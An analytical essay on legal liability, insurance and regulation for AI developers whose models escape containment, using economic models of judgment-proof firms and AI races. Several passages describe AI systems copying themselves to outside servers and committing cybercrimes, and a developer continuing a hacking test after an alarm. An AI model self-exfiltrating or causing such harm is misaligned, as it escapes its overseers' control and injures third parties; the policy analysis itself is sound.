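The complaint also supports the opposite advice. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI points to its published reports and says it notified the organizations affected. If the state is right, OpenAI's mistake was to disclose only some of what it knew, which gave the state evidence of carelessness and a reason to allege a cover-up.

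Other developers will see the first lesson more easily, because they can watch what happens to a company that discloses an escape. A company that successfully hides one never appears in court, and nobody has yet caught and punished a company for hiding one. This may help explain why OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53. A company that has already disclosed its failures is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must disclose theirs.

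California could correct the impression in this case without a new law. When judges set penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, they consider how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was. If the state wins, it could ask for low penalties for incidents that OpenAI disclosed on its own and the maximum for any it withheld. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, though, so the difference might be small.

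## When the harm exceeds what the defendant can pay

A court can take no more than a developer has, whether the developer reports an escape or hides it. A defendant is *judgment-proof* if the harm exceeds its assets and insurance, so that it cannot pay the full damages. Even a company that can pay $50 billion is judgment-proof against a claim for $500 billion. Its victims lose most of their compensation, and the company has less reason to prevent the harm than if it had to pay in full.

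### How limited assets weaken deterrence

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the effect on precautions. Let x be the amount an injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, L the harm, and A the injurer's assets. Society does best if the injurer chooses the x that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × L

An injurer that is strictly liable but can lose only A will instead minimize

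x + p(x) × min(A, L)

where min(A, L) is the smaller of the two. Society wants the injurer to keep spending until another dollar lowers the probability of an accident by only 1/L. An injurer with assets below L stops sooner, once another dollar lowers it by less than 1/A. For a single precaution that costs B and lowers the probability from P₀ to P₁, the injurer goes ahead only if

B < (P₀ − P₁) × min(A, L)

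This is the Hand formula with the loss capped at the injurer's assets.

In the running example, if an escape would do $500 billion in harm, better containment is worth 0.008 × $500 billion = $4 billion a year to society. It is worth only 0.008 × $50 billion = $400 million a year to a developer that can pay at most $50 billion.

| Yearly cost of containment | Is it worth the cost to society? | Does the developer pay for it? |
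|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion | Yes | No |
| $5 billion | No | No |

Limited assets therefore distort only decisions about precautions that cost between $400 million and $4 billion a year. Many useful precautions cost far less, such as cutting a test network off from the internet or halting a run for a few days after an alarm. Holding back a profitable model for several months could easily cost an amount within that range.

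In Shavell's model, care takes effort rather than money. If care costs money, the distortion is slightly smaller, because some of that money would otherwise have gone to victims. This hardly matters when accidents are rare. A developer that spent $1 billion on containment would reduce its expected damages payments by about $2 million a year.

Limited assets weaken the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful injurer owes nothing under negligence. If a court would treat the lack of better containment as careless, the developer expects to pay 1% × $50 billion = $500 million a year without it and nothing with it. The developer would therefore spend up to $500 million a year on better containment, compared with $400 million under strict liability. But according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002), strict liability can produce more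 care than negligence when care costs money. In this example, neither rule would lead the developer to spend $1 billion. Limited assets also make strict liability less able to deter projects that aren't worth their risk, since the developer would expect to pay only $100 million a year for the 0.2% risk that remains with better containment.

### Harms that leave nobody to sue

Some harms would defeat a damages claim even against a company with unlimited money. Let q be the chance that, after the harm, there is still a working court and somebody able to bring a claim. The developer's expected payment is then

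p × q × min(A, L)

If an escaped AI system killed most people or brought down the legal system, q would be close to zero, so containment would save the developer almost nothing in damages, however rich it was. The developer's staff and owners would have a strong reason to prevent such a disaster, because they would suffer it too, but a law on damages would not strengthen that reason.

Insurance and larger reserves increase the money available for damages, so they help when a company is too poor to pay. They don't help when there is no chance that the developer will be held liable. In that case, only a rule that imposes a burden on the developer before the catastrophe can influence its behavior.

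### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

Texas oil and gas producers could once leave the state to clean up their old wells by going bankrupt. From March 2002, each producer had to post a bond, a financial guarantee against unpaid cleanup costs, when its yearly license came up for renewal. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured what happened. The state had assigned each producer's renewal month, so he could compare producers that had just come under the rule with similar ones that had not yet done so. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives these figures:

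| Outcome | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry in a year | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| The same, among the smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| The same, among the largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Abandoned wells per lease, among producers that left | about 0.08 | about 0.025 |
| Abandoned wells left behind each month | about 16 | about 3 |

Output among the smallest 80% of producers fell by about 5% when they became bonded, but did not change measurably when they renewed in other years. Violations of state rules fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that large drillers' violations of water protection rules barely changed, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the market. The figures on wells and violations are somewhat weaker evidence than the figures on companies leaving the market, because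 they mostly compare one period with another. But the pattern is what Shavell's model predicts, since companies that could already pay for their damage had little reason to change.

A modest financial guarantee can drive out the most reckless companies and still leave taxpayers with most of the bill. In Texas, bonds did not ensure that oil and gas producers could pay for all their cleanup. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* puts the cost of cleaning up the state's wells at $37.9 billion, while Texas holds bonds worth $565 million. The state had more than 12,000 orphaned wells by April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026).

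Underground fuel tanks provide evidence about insurance. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring gas stations to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with $1 million of coverage. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every owner about the same fee, typically $100 per tank a year, whether the tank was new or rusting. By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and sent owners to private insurers from July 1995.

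*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. The share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to its neighbors. That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. One insurer's prices help explain the drop. Its base premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for an old single-walled one, so many owners saved money by replacing tanks before they leaked.

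The Michigan study compares two kinds of insurance that both covered the owners' losses, so it is evidence that premiums should follow risk, not that any insurance is better than none. Fines would probably have worked less well on such small businesses. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that small companies escape fines by declaring bankruptcy, which limits the incentive fines create.

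### Very large companies

Four-fifths of the Texas producers had yearly revenue below about $1.05 million. An AI developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much every 11 minutes. If it caused a $1 billion harm, such a developer would resemble the large producers, which had enough at stake before the rule, but if the harm were $500 billion, it would be closer to the small ones. The studies provide little evidence about how its managers would respond, because no company in them faced a loss that was both enormous and very unlikely.

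Even if investors value the developer at $1 trillion, it may be unable to pay for the larger harm of $500 billion. A share price mostly reflects profits that investors expect in later years. Those profits depend on customers, staff and regulators, who may all turn against a company whose model has just done that much damage. Shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, so victims generally cannot recover the shares' earlier value from them.

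Other creditors may also be paid before the victims. IEEFA's *Cleaned Out*, on bankruptcy in the oil industry, notes that lenders with a claim on particular assets have the highest priority. A developer that has borrowed against its chips and data centers therefore has less left for victims. Its most valuable asset may be the weights of its models, and a court would be reluctant to auction the model that had caused the disaster. Legal costs further reduce what victims receive. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) cites a survey in which victims received only 42% of what defendants in US tort cases paid. At that rate, $50 billion would give the victims $21 billion, about 4% of their losses.

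Large companies can sometimes pay more than their existing assets suggest. BP has paid over $65 billion for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, partly out of later profits, and avoided bankruptcy. The California utility PG&E went bankrupt after its equipment started deadly wildfires that destroyed homes. It set up a $13.5 billion trust for the victims, but about half of that was in its own shares, so their compensation depended partly on how the company did afterward.

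Deterrence also depends on what shareholders would lose, which may be more than victims could collect. If a harmful escape would wipe out the whole $1 trillion, containment would save shareholders an average of 0.008 × $1 trillion = $8 billion a year. That is twice its value to society, and far more than the $400 million figure, which counts only damages. The size of this potential loss is a strong reason to doubt that the richest developers would ignore a catastrophe just because they couldn't pay for it. However, much of the loss would come from customers leaving, which would happen under any liability rule. The loss also depends on somebody tracing the copy and on the government not rescuing the company.

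Rich companies can also move risks to poorer ones. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than wells that had not changed hands, and the results were especially poor after sales to small companies. Some of those sales made economic sense, because small companies can run old wells more cheaply. An AI developer could shift risk in a similar way by leaving its riskiest tests to a contractor or subsidiary with few assets.

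### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

The next table compares possible remedies for the $500 billion harm. Each insurance premium or advance charge equals the average loss it covers. Better containment is worth $4 billion a year to society under every remedy.

| Rule | Yearly saving to the developer from better containment | Does it pay $1 billion for containment? | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
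| Strict liability alone | $400 million | No | $50 billion |
| Minimum assets of $100 billion | $800 million | No | $100 billion |
| Full insurance, premium based on containment | $4 billion | Yes | $500 billion |
| Full insurance, fixed premium | Nothing | No | $500 billion |
| Pool of five developers, each paying up to $50 billion | $400 million, plus $1.6 billion to the other four | Only if the pool requires it | $250 billion |
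| Advance charge for the $450 billion it cannot pay | $4 billion | Yes | $50 billion, plus any charges the state has saved |

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full insurance unless the law requires it, because much of the premium would cover losses the company would never have to pay itself. The developer's fair premium would be $5 billion a year with ordinary containment and $1 billion with better containment. If the insurer can tell the difference, better containment saves the developer $4 billion in premiums, which is more than the $1 billion the measure costs, so the developer buys it.

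If the insurer cannot see the difference, it charges the same premium either way, and full cover removes even the $400 million incentive the developer had before. Economists call this weakening of care *moral hazard*. Shavell's later article identifies a second form, which affects companies that would go bankrupt even with partial insurance. Paying the premium leaves them with less to lose in an accident. A developer that paid $5 billion for partial cover would have only $45 billion left to lose.

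A minimum-asset rule avoids moral hazard because the developer keeps its own money at risk. But it excludes companies according to their wealth, not the harm they are likely to do. A developer whose better containment keeps its average harm to $1 billion a year might well be able to pay that much, yet a rule requiring $500 billion in assets would shut it down. In Shavell's model, some minimum is worthwhile if the average gain from the activity is below the average harm done by people who take no care, and the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. A well-designed insurance requirement does better than any asset rule if insurers can observe care; otherwise either may be better.

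Nobody sells $500 billion of liability cover. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, together hold capital in the high hundreds of billions of dollars, and they need it for hurricanes, earthquakes and other risks. A more realistic requirement of $20 billion in cover on top of the developer's assets would raise the yearly saving from containment to at most $560 million. That would help, but it would still be too little to pay for the $1 billion measure.

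### What insurers cover, and when they reduce risk

Insurers are mostly taking on the smaller AI risks. Tran reports that major insurers are piloting policies for financial losses from chatbot errors. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use a standard clause that excludes generative AI from a business's general liability policy. Cyber policies sold through Lloyd's of London must exclude state-backed attacks that badly impair a country's ability to function, which could matter in case D if the strangers worked for a government. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought that figure too high. Cover of $300 million would pay for less than 0.1% of the larger harm.

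Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurance makes accidents less likely despite moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the article. In one example, which closely resembles case A, a model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Trout thinks insurers can do the most good in accidents like this, which are rare and catastrophic and harm strangers. Customers injured by a product can switch to another supplier, but the hospital in case A was never a customer.

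The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes for Regulation* argues that government regulators generally have no informational advantage and are not paid for performance. An insurer, by contrast, loses its own money when it misjudges a risk. Insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, or make it pay the first part of any loss. American car insurers jointly fund a research institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings.

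The record is mixed, though. Trout also cites cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. Competition among insurers can make this worse, because a developer with a demanding insurer can look for a less demanding one.

The effect of insurance on self-copying depends largely on which precautions an insurer can check. An insurer could confirm that a test network has no route to the internet, much as it checks whether a fuel tank has double walls. It would be harder to judge whether tired staff will stop a valuable test at night. An insurer that asked only whether OpenAI had monitoring would have given it a discount, even though staff let the hacking test continue after the June alarm.

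Insurance would also do little in case B, where a user tells a model to spread, because insurers do not pay for harm that a policyholder causes on purpose.

Trout recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, preferably from a single specialist insurer that the leading developers jointly own. A single insurer could fund research that helps all of them and would not have to cut prices to keep customers. The law would forbid a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary, because the same money would still be at stake. But an insurer owned by developers might share their optimism, and no competitor would expose its mistakes.

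### Punitive damages for near misses

In 2024, Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a model did limited damage, but the same failure could easily have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk, even if nobody at the company had acted maliciously.

Suppose, as before, that 99 in every 100 harmful escapes cost $1 billion and the other costs $500 billion. The developer can pay only $50 billion of the largest loss, which leaves $450 billion unpaid. Spreading that over the 99 smaller cases adds about $4.5 billion to each award. If the developer can pay each award when it is due, its average payments then match the harm it causes. This would work even if the largest harm destroyed the courts, as long as smaller cases came first. Victims would then collect nothing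 after the catastrophe, so the additional award would be about $5.1 billion.

The additional award depends heavily on the estimated odds of catastrophe. If one escape in 1,000 were catastrophic, the award would be about $450 million. If one in ten were, it would be $50 billion, and the developer could not pay both that and the $1 billion in ordinary damages. Experts' estimates of the odds would differ by at least this much, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. A developer might also concentrate on preventing the incidents that lead to lawsuits, which may not be the ones most likely to become catastrophes, and the additional award would give it more reason to hide small escapes.

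Existing law would allow few awards of this kind. To get punitive damages in California, a claimant must prove something worse than carelessness by clear and convincing evidence. The Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive to ordinary damages. That limit would permit $4.5 billion in punitive damages on top of $1 billion in ordinary damages. But if the only ordinary damages were the hospital's $3 million, $4.5 billion would be 1,500 times that amount, far above the limit.

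One US Supreme Court decision helps claimants who want a court to consider harm that almost happened, but a later one makes their case harder. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in ordinary damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and most people whom an escaped copy might have killed would be outside it.

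A legislature could avoid some of these problems by charging the developer a civil penalty for the risk and paying it into a victims' fund. Then the patient in case A would not receive billions of dollars for one allergic reaction. The state would still need a credible estimate of the odds.

### Owners and managers

If a developer cannot pay, the law could also make its parent company or a major investor liable. This would make more assets available for compensation, and would help most if the parent or investor can also control how the developer tests its models. US courts sometimes hold owners responsible for a company's debts, but usually only if the owners have misused the company, for instance by treating its money as their own. Courts seldom do so just because the company had too little capital.

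In 1991, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making all shareholders pay a company's unpaid tort debts in proportion to their holdings. If the developer had one billion shares and could not pay $450 billion of what it owed, each shareholder would owe $450 per share. Investors would then have a reason to ask about containment before buying shares. Collecting from millions of people in many countries would be difficult, and some of them would have no money. Wealthy investors might also sell their shares to people whom victims could not sue.

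Managers have too little money to compensate the victims, but the threat of prison, as in the Hawley–Murphy bill, can influence them even when the company's assets are exhausted. Shavell (1986) accepts that criminal penalties can work when the threat of damages cannot, but notes that they are costly to impose. Prosecutors must also prove individual fault, which may be hard if a warning reached engineers but not their superiors.

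### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident at a nuclear power plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined $60 million of private insurance per plant with $500 million of government money, and capped total liability. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by the industry.

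Today each large nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly installments. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to decide what else to do for victims.

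A similar pool of five AI developers, each contributing up to $50 billion after an escape, would provide up to $250 billion. The developer responsible would still lose no more than $50 billion, so better containment would still save it an average of only $400 million a year. But the same containment would save the five developers together an average of 0.008 × $250 billion = $2 billion a year, so they would gain from requiring one another to adopt the $1 billion measure. Nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

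Inspections would be harder in AI, because competing developers would have to reveal their security arrangements and unreleased models to one another. The pool would also have to decide whether to admit small or careless developers, and it would not cover strangers who obtained the weights.

The cap is a bigger weakness because it reduces the developer's financial incentive to improve containment. If Congress limited the developer's liability to $16 billion, better containment would save it only about $130 million a year, less than a third of what it would save without a cap. Nuclear operators have other strong reasons to be careful, including federal licensing and the value of the reactor itself. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims after Three Mile Island, whereas cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. An AI developer has less of its own property at risk, since an escaped copy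 does not damage its data center and it still has the original weights.

Tran notes that governments sometimes act as insurer of last resort for nuclear accidents, but questions whether public money should support private technological risks that do not clearly produce a public good. A publicly backed fund is easier to justify if it pays victims and then recovers what it can from the developer than if it relieves the developer of its debt.

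### Paying in advance

The government could charge a developer each year for the risk its models impose on other people. US vaccine makers already pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against, and the money compensates people injured by vaccines.

In the running example, a charge covering the $450 billion that the developer couldn't pay would be 1% × $450 billion = $4.5 billion a year with ordinary containment and 0.2% × $450 billion = $900 million with better containment. Better containment would therefore save the developer $3.6 billion a year in charges and $400 million in expected damages, which together equal the full benefit to society. The charge works even for disasters that would destroy the courts, because the developer pays it before they happen.

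The charge must fall when a developer improves containment. A flat tax on the computing power used in training would make developers train less but would not reward the careful ones, which was also the mistake of the state tank funds. Setting the right charge requires estimating how likely each developer is to lose control of a model, and a government agency would lose no money of its own if its estimate were wrong.

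An agency that knew enough to vary the charge according to containment could instead require the containment. A requirement would be easier to enforce, and it would bind a developer with little money. But after meeting it, the developer would pay nothing for the remaining 0.2% risk, whereas the charge would still cost it $900 million a year.

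## Whether liability deters developers who are racing

A developer that takes time to improve containment may fall behind its rivals, which can cost it far more than the containment itself. Developers also have reasons to prevent escapes besides avoiding damages, so the threat of a lawsuit makes them safer only if it changes what they would otherwise have done.

### Incentives that already exist

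The fear of losing customers gives developers little reason to prevent harm to strangers, such as the hospital in case A. Trout points out that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company has less reason to prevent one than the industry as a whole does. Trout adds that founders' overconfidence and the hope of a government rescue can also lead companies to take too little care.

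Regulation has added little pressure so far. On September 29, 2026, five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

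A catastrophe would hurt developers too, but most of the harm would fall on other people, and each developer considers only its own losses. Liability is meant to make developers account for the harm to others as well. It adds the least deterrence when an AI system's escape would ruin the company anyway, because victims cannot collect money that the company has already lost by losing its customers.

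### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

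Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost:

(ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

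If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
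|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals usually make disaster more likely, because each team is less likely to win with its precautions in place, so it has less to lose by cutting them. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams then makes the winner more likely to be a capable one, which can be careful and still win.

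Information raises the risk because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. However, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that public information is less dangerous than private information because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. The exception is when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

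Armstrong and colleagues do not include damages, but the model can accommodate them. Suppose a winner that causes a disaster must pay d, measured as a fraction of the prize. Winning is then worth s − (1 − s) × d, and each unit of extra risk costs the winner 1 + d. If e = 1 and nobody knows any capabilities, the balance becomes

s = μ/n + d/(1 + d)

With five teams and μ = 2, damages worth a tenth of the prize would lower the chance of disaster from 60% to 51%, and damages worth half the prize would lower it to 27%. Liability deters strongly here because disaster is so likely that every team expects to pay if it wins. It would deter much less if the chance were around 1% a year, as in the running example. The calculation also assumes that a court can still collect damages after the disaster.

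### A delay that costs $5 billion

Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of winning a market worth $100 billion. One of them could hold back its next model for three months to install better containment, which would protect the model for the year before a newer one replaces it. The delay would lower that developer's chance of winning to 15%, and the other four would share the five percentage points equally. The delay would therefore cost the developer $5 billion in expected value.

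For an escape that would do $500 billion in harm, the containment saves the developer an average of $400 million in damages if the developer can pay at most $50 billion, and $4 billion if it can pay in full. The developer does not delay in either case.

This is a bad result for society even when the developer pays for all the harm it causes. The delay would prevent an average of $4 billion in harm, and the $5 billion that the developer would lose would go to its rivals. Customers would lose something by waiting three months for the model, but probably much less. Liability makes a developer count the harm it does to others, but the developer still counts its rivals' gain as a cost.

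Equal liability may not solve the problem, even though no developer would fall behind or bear the $5 billion cost if all five delayed equally. The next table shows why by comparing one developer's position with what would happen if nobody delayed.

| The developer's choice | If its four rivals go ahead | If its four rivals delay |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | $0 | +$5 billion |
| Delay, and could pay all damages | −$1 billion | +$4 billion |
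| Delay, and could pay at most $50 billion | −$4.6 billion | +$0.4 billion |

Each developer does better by going ahead in both columns, so all five go ahead, although they would all be better off if everybody delayed. Imposing the same liability on every developer changes this only if a delay saves each of them more than $5 billion.

Developers might still delay together if each could see and respond to what the others were doing. A developer that expected its rivals to delay only if it did would be choosing between $0 and a gain of $4 billion, or $0.4 billion if its assets were limited. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

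*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and models their problem with two companies. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does. If both companies are rational, know this about each other and can see at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If monitoring is slow, both may race until disaster. They will do so if each thinks the other is likely to be a reckless company that never stops. Liability can therefore give developers a reason to want a joint delay, but they also need monitoring and some trust to carry it out.

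Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much even perfect liability would achieve. In it, three developers race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. This takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 6%. If only one developer slowed to that pace, the chance would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one from the common limit.

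Gan also calculates what happens if each developer still competes for the prize but counts all the danger its research creates for the three companies, instead of a third of it. This is close to a liability rule under which damages are always collected in full, although Gan does not describe it that way. The chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, which closes about 61% of the gap between racing and the common limit. If the chance starts at 25% instead of 75%, the same change closes about 80% of the gap. These figures are illustrations, because Gan set the strength of competition so that developers would spend half their computing power on research.

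Other incentives also affect whether the developer accepts a delay that costs it $5 billion. If the fear of losing customers already made containment worth $2 billion to the developer, full liability would raise that to $6 billion and the developer would delay, but liability limited to its assets would raise it to only $2.4 billion. Limited liability changes the decision only if the other incentives are worth between $4.6 billion and $5 billion, which would be a coincidence. If shareholders believed that an escape would wipe out a $1 trillion company, containment would be worth $8 billion a year to them, and they would want the delay even without the threat of damages.

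### Rivals that liability does not reach

Suppose one of the five developers is abroad, beyond the reach of American courts. If the other four delay, each loses 1.25 percentage points to it, worth $1.25 billion. If they could pay all damages, they still gain from a joint delay because each saves $4 billion. If their limited assets reduce that saving to $400 million, each loses a net $850 million. One foreign rival is therefore a weaker objection to a liability rule when the rule is well enforced.

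Governments may see more at stake than market share. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, finds that a state that is behind usually avoids a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. A more hostile state may cut corners on safety while it is still behind. Even a large damages award in California would do little to deter such a state.

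A domestic company can also have little to lose from liability. For a developer with $1 billion in assets, better containment saves 0.008 × $1 billion = $8 million in expected damages, whereas a delay might end its chance of catching up. Companies that fall behind are probably the most tempted to take risks, and also the least able to pay for the resulting harm.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) supports the first half of that claim with an experiment in which 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, they chose between a safe move worth one step and an unsafe move worth one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants played at least five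 rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and similarly if they were falling behind. If companies behave the same way, increasing a possible penalty will deter them less than reassuring each developer that its rivals are also being careful. But the researchers had not planned the analyses that found these two effects, and a game among individuals differs greatly from a board deciding whether to risk $50 billion. The planned comparison also began at 60%, so it cannot show what happens when a company that expected to pay nothing begins to expect liability.

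Doubt about enforcement reduces the threat of liability in proportion. If a developer thinks victims have only a 25% chance of tracing a copy and winning in court, a $4 billion saving shrinks to $1 billion and a $400 million saving to $100 million. The law is also uncertain. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question. Legal uncertainty makes some companies more cautious, but a company in a race has a strong reason to bet that it won't be held liable.

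Managers may give even less weight to damages that a court will award years later. If a manager treats money due in a year as worth a sixth less than money today, $4 billion due in ten years counts for about $650 million. The manager may also have left the company by then. Dean Ball argues in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because the costs are so extreme that managers tend to put them aside. Yearly insurance premiums help because they are due now.

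### Liability and regulation compared

If a regulator required every domestic developer to install the containment before release, none would lose ground to a domestic rival by complying. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares liability with regulation using four factors. The paper is about ordinary accidents and its factors don't include racing, so racing is an additional reason to regulate.

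Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than the government does, because it lets them choose their own precautions. AI developers know far more than any agency about their unreleased models and test environments. That advantage is smaller for simple precautions, since an inspector can check whether a test network can reach the internet. It is also smaller for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody knows what that chance is.

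Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, but warns that negligence liability discourages developers from investigating poorly understood risks, although society depends heavily on them to do so. He concludes that regulation before harm occurs is urgently needed, with government bodies or independent experts checking that developers study and reduce their risks properly.

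Regulation works better than liability when the harm exceeds what a company can pay, because the company has to comply before anything goes wrong. A rich developer can pay for an escape that causes $1 billion in harm, so ability to pay is little reason to prefer regulation in that case. It is a strong reason not to rely on liability for an escape that causes $500 billion in harm.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when developers are likely to avoid a lawsuit, as they are with self-copying systems. Victims may not learn whose copy harmed them, a developer may hide the escape, and a copy may still be running after the deadline for suing has passed. An inspector, by contrast, can find weak containment in a laboratory without having to trace a copy to its developer.

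Liability usually has lower administrative costs than regulation, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator must inspect careful and careless companies alike. This is a weak reason to prefer liability for the leading developers, because there are so few of them to inspect. It is a much stronger reason for the thousands of people who modify small open-weight models. No agency could supervise them all, although most of them could not pay for the harm from a serious escape either.

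Two of the four factors thus favor regulation for the leading developers, and the other two favor liability less than they usually would. The working-paper version of the article, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), concludes that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. A model that can break into hospital computer systems seems to pose such a hazard.

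*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies sometimes escape paying for harm. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would if there were no liability, and liability gives companies that know of a special danger a reason to exceed that standard. For self-copying, the standard could cover basic containment, secure weights and a working shutdown switch, while courts deal with failures that regulators did not anticipate, such as a company ignoring an alarm.

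### Evidence on liability and innovation

Opponents of AI liability often argue that it would slow useful research. Evidence from other industries suggests that the effect depends on the size of the liability and who bears it.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. At low and moderate costs, companies with higher liability costs spent more on research and introduced more new products. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing methods, which makes sense if companies were trying to design products that would not lead to lawsuits. At very high liability costs, the effect became negative.

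*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) examines a sudden increase in liability. Around 1990, after a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients with faulty implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed. Large suppliers of such materials then stopped selling them for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly. Congress gave the suppliers legal protection in 1998.

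The implant study's warning applies more to cloud companies than to AI developers. Implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, so it could easily give them up. A cloud company that faced a catastrophic claim for renting servers to a small laboratory might likewise stop renting to such laboratories. A developer whose whole business is frontier AI is less likely to leave. This supports the ARCH Act's exemption for cloud companies, at least for those that had no warning of the danger.

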